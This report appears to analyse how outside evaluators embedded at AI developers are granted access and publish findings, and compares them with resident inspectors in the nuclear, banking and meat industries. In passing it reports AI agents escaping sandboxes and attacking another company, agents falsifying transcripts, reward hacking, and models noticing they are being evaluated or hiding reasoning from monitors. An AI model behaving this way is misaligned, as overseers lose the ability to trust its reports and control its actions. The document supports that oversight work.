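Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has also proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private, CNA reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could protect its secrets by supervising evaluators and keeping them physically apart from operations they are not reviewing. However, these precautions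 could also stop employees from mentioning concerns to evaluators in casual conversation.

Tips are also limited, because staff can report only what they know. An employee may know that a manager ignored a warning or rushed an approval, but perhaps no one on the staff knows what thousands of agents did overnight, so the team still needs to read transcripts.

### Detection and penalties

Game theorists use a model called the inspection game to study whether checking makes someone obey a rule. In the model, a company can gain by breaking the rule, and an inspector doesn't have time to check everything. In the simplest version, the company complies when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain.

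Imagine that a company could save $10 million by skipping a safety check it had promised to carry out. The penalty needed to deter it depends on how likely the team is to find out:

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion |
| 16% | $62.5 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |
| 100% | $10 million |

Better access can make up for weaker leverage to some extent. A team that raises its chance of detection from 16 to 80 per cent can deter the company with a fifth of the penalty it needed before. But if the penalty is only $5 million, the company comes out $5 million ahead even if the team catches it every time. The team cannot deter the company at all if there is no penalty or if the company is certain that nobody will find out.

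The penalty could be a delayed release, lost customers or public embarrassment instead of a fine. Most of these require someone outside the team to learn of the finding and act on it. If the team has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a violation but only half its findings reach anyone who can impose a penalty, the effective chance of detection is 40 per cent. The penalty then has to exceed $25 million instead of $12.5 million.

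Evaluators may also face a penalty for harsh reports. Companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," says Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A team that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, which makes the company's expected penalty even smaller.

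The company's chance of being caught also depends on how predictable the team is. Suppose the team has time to examine three of ten areas each quarter. If it chooses them at random and keeps the choice secret, a violation in any one area has a 30 per cent chance of falling within the review. If the company knows the three areas in advance, it can follow the rules there and break them in the other seven. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments, at a time the evaluator chooses, among the options for an embedded team.

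Many of the faults evaluators have found so far do not fit this model, because the companies apparently did not know about them. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours without anyone having to threaten it. A company may be less willing to fix a fault when the repair would delay a valuable model or require it to run expensive monitors on much more of its traffic. Penalties matter most when the company knows about the problem and would save money by leaving it alone.

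### The supply of evaluators

Krell's solution is to enlarge the team as the models become more capable, but there are few people to recruit. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom says the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees in March 2024. Putting six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, nearly twice as many as METR employed then.

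Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Experienced evaluators are harder to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. A team that excludes everyone with such ties will have even fewer candidates.

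Evaluators are already short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment, NPR reports. Other testers told Axios that they sometimes had days where they once had weeks. Researchers also often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

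An embedded team avoids some of this rush because it can learn a company's systems once and keep working between releases. But its members have to come from the same few organisations. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to move staff from research and pre-release testing to embedded teams, although they think growing demand could enlarge the field over time. Until then, a larger embedded team at one company may leave fewer people to test other companies' models.

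## What access does the team need, and what have companies granted?

Because there are so few evaluators, what each of them can see matters a great deal. The most detailed standard comes from Charnock and colleagues, who set out in September 2026 what an embedded team should examine, how it should gather evidence and how long it should stay. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own arrangements over the next two months, and Anthropic's is much closer to the standard.

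### What the team should examine

Charnock and colleagues would begin with three areas they regard as a minimum: agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security, and model alignment. All three matter for internal use, and outsiders can hardly judge any of them without employee-level access.

A review of monitoring should follow a flag from the monitor to the person who acts on it. The early exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI dealt mainly with which agents the monitors covered and how easily an agent could fool them. The standard also covers whether a flag reaches the right reviewer in time. Much monitoring happens after an agent has acted, so even a correct flag may come too late. Delay is especially harmful during training, because the flagged behaviour may already be shaping the model. The team would therefore look at how long flags wait for review, which ones the filters discard and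 what the company did about earlier incidents.

Permissions and security determine what an agent could do if monitoring failed. Evaluators would check which data, tools and credentials agents can reach, and how the company decides to expand that access. They could also instruct a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox the company routinely uses. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, so a team there would want to know what the others do and why they need less containment. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment of these controls, although the incidents of summer 2026 all involved agents that got out of test environments or reached the internet from them.

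Alignment requires the most access and expertise. The team would test checkpoints from throughout training, because bad behaviour can appear midway and then no longer be visible. For example, while OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. If such remarks later disappear, the model may have stopped thinking this way or only stopped writing it down.

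Errors in training can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of what it is doing. Anthropic found that a technical fault had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, even if that reasoning doesn't reflect what it is doing. An outsider needs the training records to find such a fault. Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators ask the company's researchers whether their alignment techniques will still work on the models they will have in three, six and twelve months, and that evaluators test new techniques before the company relies on them.

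Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do comparable work, plus anything else they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. They need to be able to request more because nobody can list in advance everything a review will need. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had to request a more comprehensive set of transcripts because what OpenAI first gave them had limitations. Developers should explain their refusals because an evaluator otherwise cannot tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing.

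### Systems, staff and documents

Suppose a company claims to monitor 99 per cent of its agents' activity. The safety team might read in a document how the company calculated the figure, learn from an engineer that the calculation leaves out a new cluster of computers, and then run an agent on that cluster to see whether the monitors detect it. These steps require access to documents, staff and systems, and a team without any one of the three could easily accept the figure.

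Direct access to systems lets evaluators test what a safeguard does in practice. They can send a harmful action through the whole process and check whether the monitor receives it, flags it and alerts a person. This can expose faults in the connections between systems that work well enough separately. A mock attack on a live system may set off false alarms or interrupt someone's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts.

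Staff know things that nobody has written down. When METR assessed four developers in early 2026, an Anthropic employee told it that strengthening training environments was the company's main defence against reward hacks. An evaluator who hears this knows which environments to test and can ask what happens when a reward hack gets past them. Evaluators who attend meetings can check whether managers follow the written procedure when deciding whether to release a model. Internal messages can reveal disagreements that never reach a formal report, but they mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. People may also move awkward conversations elsewhere once they know that evaluators are reading.

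Documents show how a safeguard has performed over time, while a live test shows only how it works that day. Incident logs record how it handled real misbehaviour over several months, and the company's own test reports may reveal that a high catch rate came from weak attacks. But records can be incomplete or false. Investigators at OpenAI, for example, caught agents falsifying transcripts. Companies also worry that documents they share will end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a US federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

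### Length and timing

A review with a fixed end date is the easiest to arrange because both sides know how much staff time it will take. It is also the most likely to stop too early, because evaluators must choose the length before they understand the systems, and a deadline discourages them from following up surprising findings. A flexible review avoids this by continuing until the team has completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. But the two sides may then disagree about whether the evidence is enough, and the company may want a maximum length to limit costs.

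Neither kind of review covers what happens after the evaluators leave. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because developers keep adding models, tools and permissions, and keep changing their monitoring. A permanent team can follow a repair until it is finished and check that it still works a month later. It also doesn't have to negotiate a new agreement and relearn the systems for each review. However, it constantly occupies evaluators, who are scarce, and they may grow too close to the people they assess.

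If a company that cannot yet host a permanent team chooses when to invite evaluators, it may invite them only when it expects a good result. A regular schedule removes that choice and lets evaluators compare one review with the next, but it also gives the company time to tidy up beforehand. Charnock and colleagues would add reviews after particular events, such as a serious incident, a large gain in capability or a change in what agents may do. The company usually learns of these events first, though, so evaluators have to rely on it to tell them.

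Unannounced reviews show what an ordinary day looks like better than announced ones do. They are awkward for visitors, who may need vetting, a company laptop and an escort before they can start. A permanent team already has laptops and permissions, so it can open a monitoring queue without an appointment. This is another reason to have a permanent team, provided it does not need approval for each new thing it looks at.

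### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Charnock and colleagues propose nearly the same comparison.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture, or internal design, of its models. According to Clubic, the company fears that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the risk at issue warrants it. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they are collaborating with Anthropic on something else.

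These exclusions leave most of the standard intact. But Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to look for misalignment in customers' use of a model as well as in the company's own, which is harder without customer data. If lawyers direct an incident investigation, legal privilege could also keep the team from seeing part of it. How much this matters will depend on how often the team runs into the exclusions, which can be learned only from its reports.

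METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing, CNA reports. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. It also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

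### OpenAI's separate projects

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI gives each of four outside organisations its own subject and access. Three are carrying out assessments, while the fourth, Goodfire, mainly supports OpenAI's own researchers.

The largest project has six people from Apollo Research working inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with the three weeks METR's researcher spent at Anthropic in March. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. The team will investigate whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning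 behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. It also promised conversations with researchers and enough computing power for independent tests. The newsletter thezvi reproduced these terms in extracts from the announcement.

METR has a narrower subject at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and warnings from monitoring. According to a footnote in the announcement, METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another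 test of agent monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the shortest project, in which Transluce spends six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Both sides hope to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and learn how test results influence release decisions. The follow-up could matter more than the pilot, because a company may have excellent tests and still release a model that fails them.

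The table sets the four agreements beside the standard.

| | Subjects | Systems and records | Staff | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of Charnock and colleagues | Monitoring, permissions and security, alignment | Same as comparable employees, with a reason for each refusal | Interviews, meetings and internal messages | Continuous |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Roughly the same as risk-assessment teams, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Company encourages staff to share as with colleagues | Permanent, according to Amodei |
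| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring | People whom OpenAI selects | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misalignment in one large training run | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | None in the access listed for this project | Tied to one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Six weeks |

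OpenAI's projects concentrate on alignment. Apollo will use evidence from monitoring, but none of the assessors is assigned to study agents' permissions and security. That is a large omission for a company whose agents escaped a sandbox in July and attacked another company. thezvi also points out that nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators.

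### Does OpenAI's access match an employee's?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's terms require the assessors to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. An ordinary employee, by contrast, can ask a colleague about a worrying experiment without notifying management first.

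In his last week at OpenAI before it dismissed him, safety researcher Mikita Balesni saw outside auditors bargaining with the company for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to thezvi, two other dismissed safety researchers also saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and all three thought the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, so they knew how outsiders obtained evidence from the company. They had also just lost their jobs there, but the limits they mainly complained about can be checked in the published terms.

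Nathan Calvin, a milder critic of the announcement than the former employees, called the details of METR's project "extremely narrow". He still thought the projects were reasonable collaborations, and a welcome first step if OpenAI gave later evaluators more scope and better permissions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving both the individual assessors and the staff they may speak to. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, contrasts this with METR's request in October for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

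Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the depth of the access, saying assessors would have some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. They can also ask the company to formally confirm what they have learned in informal conversation.

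ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than employee-like access. Checkpoints and training records are sensitive, and Apollo may be able to answer its four questions without reading Slack. The difference will matter most when a clue leads outside the agreed subject, because an employee can follow it up directly, while an assessor has to ask OpenAI to widen the project.

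### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all took part in a lighter arrangement, METR's pilot of February and March 2026. METR could see the raw reasoning of each company's internal models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do, how they were used internally and how staff monitored them. This let METR compare the companies, but of the four, only Anthropic also had a METR researcher attack its monitoring from inside the company.

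UA.News reports that Google, Meta and xAI later signed the White House accord, which commits them to independent evaluations. Microsoft was not among the six signatories. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have each expressed general support for embedded assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues. An accord of this kind leaves open whether evaluators will work in the company's offices or test a model remotely, and the executives' general support does not settle what evaluators may see.

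### Trade secrets and security

Developers fear that evaluators will take valuable knowledge to a competitor. CNA reports that disputes arise because information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to its models' risks. For example, a training method can give a company a commercial advantage and also be the reason its model learned to deceive. If the company withholds all such information, evaluators cannot examine everything relevant to the model's risks.

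Some of this knowledge is in documents and code, which a company can lock down. Evaluators also learn from being around engineers, such as how they approach a problem or which methods they have abandoned. They may also overhear a conversation about an unrelated product. Searching evaluators at the door can't prevent them from leaving with what they remember. Charnock and colleagues propose vetting evaluators and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. They argue that an evaluator under strict enough rules could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to leave for a rival at once.

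Security is a separate worry, because details of sandboxes, access controls and network restrictions would help an attacker, and even a well-meaning evaluator could lose a laptop. CNA describes OpenAI using escorts and company-issued devices in the summer. These measures dealt with the problem fairly simply, and the METR and Redwood researchers still found serious faults. Other fields use similar methods, such as US patent litigation, where experts can inspect an opponent's source code on a secured computer at the opponent's lawyers' offices, but may not take copies and have each visit logged by the other side.

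Managed devices do little harm to a review as long as they have the software the evaluators need. Limits on what leaves the building are also tolerable if the team can store its evidence and return to it. Letting the developer control the evaluators' notes does more harm. Interview notes may identify an employee who criticised a manager, and an evaluator who expects the company to read them may leave the criticism out. As one remedy, Charnock and colleagues mention having lawyers review the notes or a third party hold them.

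An escort can stop a visitor from wandering into an unrelated project, but an escort who sits in on an interview can also stop an employee from speaking frankly. Private interviews would avoid this, and METR published a request for them the day before Anthropic announced its agreement. Apollo's rule about unapproved employees creates a similar problem even without an escort. An unapproved employee cannot raise a concern without OpenAI knowing, because the assessor has to tell the company before the two can have a full conversation.

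Activity logs help a developer detect whether an evaluator has copied something or opened files outside the review. They also reveal what the evaluators are interested in, so if the managers under review can read the logs, they may prepare an explanation or correct a record before the evaluators see it. The developer could keep the logs with its security staff and let them use the logs only to investigate suspected misuse. This would preserve most of the protection without letting the managers follow the inquiry.

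Restrictions on scope need the most care. Companies can sensibly withhold systems unrelated to the review, but evaluators often cannot tell what is relevant until they have started. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine limited initial permissions with a procedure for requesting more. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's terms with Apollo let OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Almost everything worth inspecting at a frontier developer could fit one of those descriptions. A refusal on these grounds would meet the GovAI standard only if OpenAI explained what harm the specific disclosure would do and why a secure room or a managed laptop would not prevent it.

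Anthropic's exclusions are narrower, but its restriction on architecture could still limit METR's assessment of agent monitoring. Much of this monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning. A new architecture might give the model more control over what it writes, or let it do more of its reasoning without writing anything. METR could look for signs of this by testing the model's behaviour. But to understand the cause, or to judge whether the next model is likely to be worse, it may need the design details Anthropic most wants to protect.

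## Who controls what the team may publish?

An embedded team can learn a lot inside a company but be unable to tell anyone else. The company usually receives the full findings in private, and what the public learns depends on the publication terms in the team's agreement.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure. At the lowest, nobody outside the company learns that the review took place. The company can still use the findings to fix faults, but it faces no public pressure to do so.

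At the next level, the evaluators announce which company they reviewed, for what purpose and on what dates. Readers can check that the company kept its promise to host a review, but they learn nothing about the results. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because people may assume that a company willing to be reviewed must have passed.

A summary adds the main findings, the recommendations, the access the team had and the limits of its work. Readers can see whether the team examined a particular safeguard and can later ask whether the company followed the recommendations, but they cannot judge whether the evidence supports the findings. A summary can also mislead by omission. A company might press the team to leave out a near miss because it harmed nobody, even though it exposed an important weakness.

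A detailed report also gives the methods, the evidence and the open questions. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues explain how they sampled messages and tried to trace them to transcripts. Readers can therefore see why the researchers distrusted the first set of transcripts and had more confidence in the last. From a summary, readers might have learned only that the final set was nearly complete.

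### Who has the last word

Editorial control is the final say over a report's conclusions, wording and emphasis. An evaluator can keep it even if the developer may redact specified categories of information, but broader categories make that control less meaningful. Almost everything an embedded team learns is non-public at first, so a developer that may remove anything non-public can remove almost any finding.

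An exit clause goes further and lets the developer block the findings altogether. In the version Charnock and colleagues describe, the evaluator would still disclose the review's purpose and dates. They note that the clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part. But a company is most likely to use it when the findings are bad, and readers may not notice a missing report if they never knew one was due.

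An attestation is a company's formal statement that something its staff told an evaluator is true. It protects against publishing an employee's mistake, and the company cannot easily disown the claim. But if evaluators need an attestation before they can publish, the company can withhold it to block any finding that rests only on what its staff have said.

### The terms companies have agreed to

Companies have not steadily loosened their terms for publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval. METR removed some supporting detail without marking each omission, but stated at the top of the report that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. Yet when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

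For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what was missing. They also stated that OpenAI had not removed anything important that the report did not mention.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.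 They stood by their substantive conclusions, but their account shows that a company can influence a report without ordering any changes.

The review of OpenAI's agent monitoring that summer had tighter terms. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier work. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that, according to the evaluators, the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, and they expected future evaluations to be more open.

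In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open by the time it announced its agreement with METR days later. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and METR does not need approval before publishing.

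Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News reports that METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material itself. Amodei's September proposal had also listed commercially sensitive information, which could cover much of what happens at a frontier developer. How much Anthropic can withhold therefore depends heavily on how strictly the contract defines its categories.

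OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo calls for two public reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Under the terms, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, "including evidence behind our conclusions", but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

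Transluce has a different restriction. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, thezvi reports.

### When an engineer reports a disabled safeguard

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that, during a training run, the company switched off the monitor that reads the model's reasoning and flags attempts to cheat, and left it off for nine days. Not all the teams below were assigned to study training, but applying their publication terms to the same discovery shows how much those terms matter.

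| Terms | What the public would hear |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | The full finding if OpenAI allowed it; otherwise perhaps only that something important was missing |
| OpenAI monitoring review | At most a general account, possibly with no notice that OpenAI had removed anything |
| METR at Anthropic | That the monitor was off, for how long, and how serious METR thinks this is |
| Apollo at OpenAI | The finding if Apollo can prove it or OpenAI attests to it, subject to redactions; otherwise that OpenAI declined to attest |
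| Transluce at OpenAI | Nothing, if the run produced a model for internal use only |

Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator's best course is to look for the gap in the monitoring records. If nine days of output are missing, Apollo can publish that without relying on the engineer. This also helps protect the engineer, because OpenAI would learn from a request for an attestation that somebody had talked, and perhaps only a few people knew about the monitor.

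If the records don't show whether the monitor ran throughout training, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to whether it did. If OpenAI declines, the public might learn only that Apollo could not establish this. That is much weaker than the engineer's account, and readers could not rule out that the engineer was mistaken. But declining to confirm something so simple invites suspicion, so OpenAI has some reason to answer.

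METR could publish more under its terms with Anthropic, but perhaps not why the monitor was switched off. If Anthropic switched it off because the monitor could not read a new architecture's output, the company could require METR to remove that reason. METR could still tell readers that it had removed architectural details and that they were important. Readers would know that the monitor had been off for nine days, but not whether the next model was likely to have the same problem. An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, would need the company's permission to publish any of this.

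Transluce's restriction covers the models about which the public has the fewest other sources. Independent researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but not one that never leaves the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of such a model. Under Transluce's terms, Wijk and colleagues could have published little about that model.

### The case for redaction

Security is the strongest reason to withhold some details. A report that explains how to evade a monitor could help both attackers and AI agents. After his exercise at Anthropic, Rein said much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on how little the agents knew about it. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a detailed account of a fault could end up in later models' training data.

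Trade secrets are another reason to limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. If a company expected evaluators to publish its training methods, it probably wouldn't let them see those methods, and the public would then lose even the evaluators' conclusions. Publishing the methods could also help rival developers build more powerful models sooner, which would work against one aim of Amodei's proposal, to help slow the pace of development.

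Removing a company's secrets from a report may also remove the evidence for its findings. Suppose METR concludes that a company can no longer trust its monitors because a new training method teaches models to hide their reasoning. If the company removes every detail of the method from the published report, outside researchers cannot check whether METR is right or look for the same fault elsewhere.

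Evaluators can help by stating whether a redaction affects their conclusions, but readers must trust that judgement too. When a reader asked about METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato said METR had removed longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details and specific language from an "assurance checklist". He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. He may well be right, but the exact wording of an assurance can matter. For example, "We know of no case in which the monitor was off" is a weaker claim than "the monitor was never off", and a reader who sees only a paraphrase may not notice the difference.

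An evaluator can often protect a secret without deleting the whole finding, either by paraphrasing a passage, as Wijk and colleagues did, or by giving a range instead of an exact figure. Security redactions could also expire. Once a company has repaired a fault and an evaluator has tested the repair, there is less reason to hide how the fault worked, unless the same weakness exists elsewhere. Details of architecture and training methods may stay valuable for longer, so a fixed expiry date would suit them less well.

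### A report every quarter

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request narrowly defined redactions. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a response explaining which recommendations it accepted, how it would carry them out and why it had rejected any important ones. It would also publish regular progress updates.

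A fixed schedule makes it harder for a company to delay bad news, because people will notice if a report is missing. The published response is at least as valuable. After the monitoring review, readers had only OpenAI's word that its patches worked. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have to publish a plan for any recommendations it accepted, and the repairs could be tested for the next quarterly report. A company could still write a vague response, so the plan should name the person responsible and give a deadline, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

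Detailed reports take time to write and review, and a team that spent three weeks of each quarter on them would lose nearly 25% of its time for investigation. But length may not be the main cause of delay. Wijk and colleagues published their detailed report ten days after their last visit to OpenAI, while the broad summary of the monitoring review came out ten weeks after the testers left. Agreeing on redaction rules and review deadlines in advance might save more time than writing a shorter report.

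Quarterly publication is too slow for a dangerous fault that needs immediate repair, so evaluators would still have to alert the developer privately. Evaluators and developers could also disagree about what the proposal means by a narrow redaction. If the developer insists that a passage reveals a trade secret, the evaluator can object publicly, but readers still cannot see the passage.

Anthropic's terms with METR on editorial control and redactions come closest to those in the proposal. Apollo's two reports in four months would be frequent enough, but the reporting stops when the pilot ends. METR's team had started work at Anthropic by 15 October 2026, so on a quarterly schedule its first report would be due by mid-January 2027.

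## What gives resident inspectors in other industries their authority?

Governments stationed inspectors inside slaughterhouses, banks and nuclear plants long before METR embedded staff at Anthropic. Some of these teams are smaller than METR's. A US nuclear plant may have only two resident inspectors, but they work for an agency that writes the safety rules, employs specialists and can close the plant.

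### Two inspectors at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US reactors, has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the 1970s. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two inspectors, and in 2022 there were about 150 in total, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can bring safety concerns to them. An inspector may stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

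Under 10 C.F.R. 50.70, a federal regulation reproduced on FindLaw, a nuclear plant must open its records, premises and activities to resident inspectors. Once they pass identity, security and radiation checks, the plant must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". It must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. An early NRC report to Congress describes residents working unescorted and fetching documents themselves. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI do not have comparable freedom to talk to staff.

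Residents take serious problems to the plant's operators and to NRC managers, and the agency decides whether to use its powers. NRC's *Enforcement Program Overview* lists three main sanctions: a formal notice of violation, a fine and an order. An order can require a particular action, or change, suspend or revoke the plant's licence. If there is a public health or safety issue, the NRC can issue an order even when the plant has broken no rule. In urgent cases, the order takes effect before the company has had a hearing. The agency publishes all its orders, and the residents' assessments appear in public quarterly reports.

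Two resident inspectors can't be expert in everything at a reactor. When Congress worried about this in the programme's early years, the NRC replied that residents were generalists who carried out broad inspections with support from specialist inspectors. According to an older edition of the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*, specialists from the regional offices, in subjects such as fire protection and radiation, might make 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant in a year.

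That support is now shrinking. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) approved changes that will cut its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 per cent. The agency justifies the changes by saying that the industry's safety record has improved. The broader regional inspections will become smaller and less frequent. Inspectors will also work remotely when documents and interviews are enough, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Every plant will keep at least two residents, so counting the inspectors on site would not reveal these cuts.

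### Banks, slaughterhouses and nuclear safeguards

The largest US banks have examiners on site continuously. They work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, or for the Federal Reserve, which supervises the banks' parent companies. Their teams can be far larger than METR's. In 2012, after JPMorgan Chase suffered huge trading losses, the Comptroller told the Senate that the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at the bank.

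The National Bank Act gives an OCC examiner power to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. Examiners usually record a problem as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank is supposed to fix. If it doesn't, the agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives. Examination reports are confidential, so the public often learns of a problem only when the agency takes formal action. Bank examiners can manage without publicity because their agency can give orders, but METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its right to publish matters more.

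Meat inspectors have the most immediate power. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, a plant that sells meat across state lines may not slaughter cattle, pigs or sheep until an inspector from the US Department of Agriculture has examined the live animals. Inspectors then examine the carcasses. Faster lines require more inspectors, from one on a slow line to seven on the fastest pig lines under the traditional system. Inspectors may enter any part of the plant at any hour, even when the plant is not operating.

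A meat inspector can condemn a carcass or stop the line on the spot, while senior officials decide whether to suspend the plant. The department can also close a plant by withdrawing its inspectors, because the plant is not allowed to operate without them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has much weaker powers. It employs its own inspectors, but a country can object to individual appointments. Under the agency's model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points" and the site's records. Inspectors visit most sites rather than being stationed there, and the agreement limits routine inspection of a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year. Cameras and seals help with monitoring between visits.

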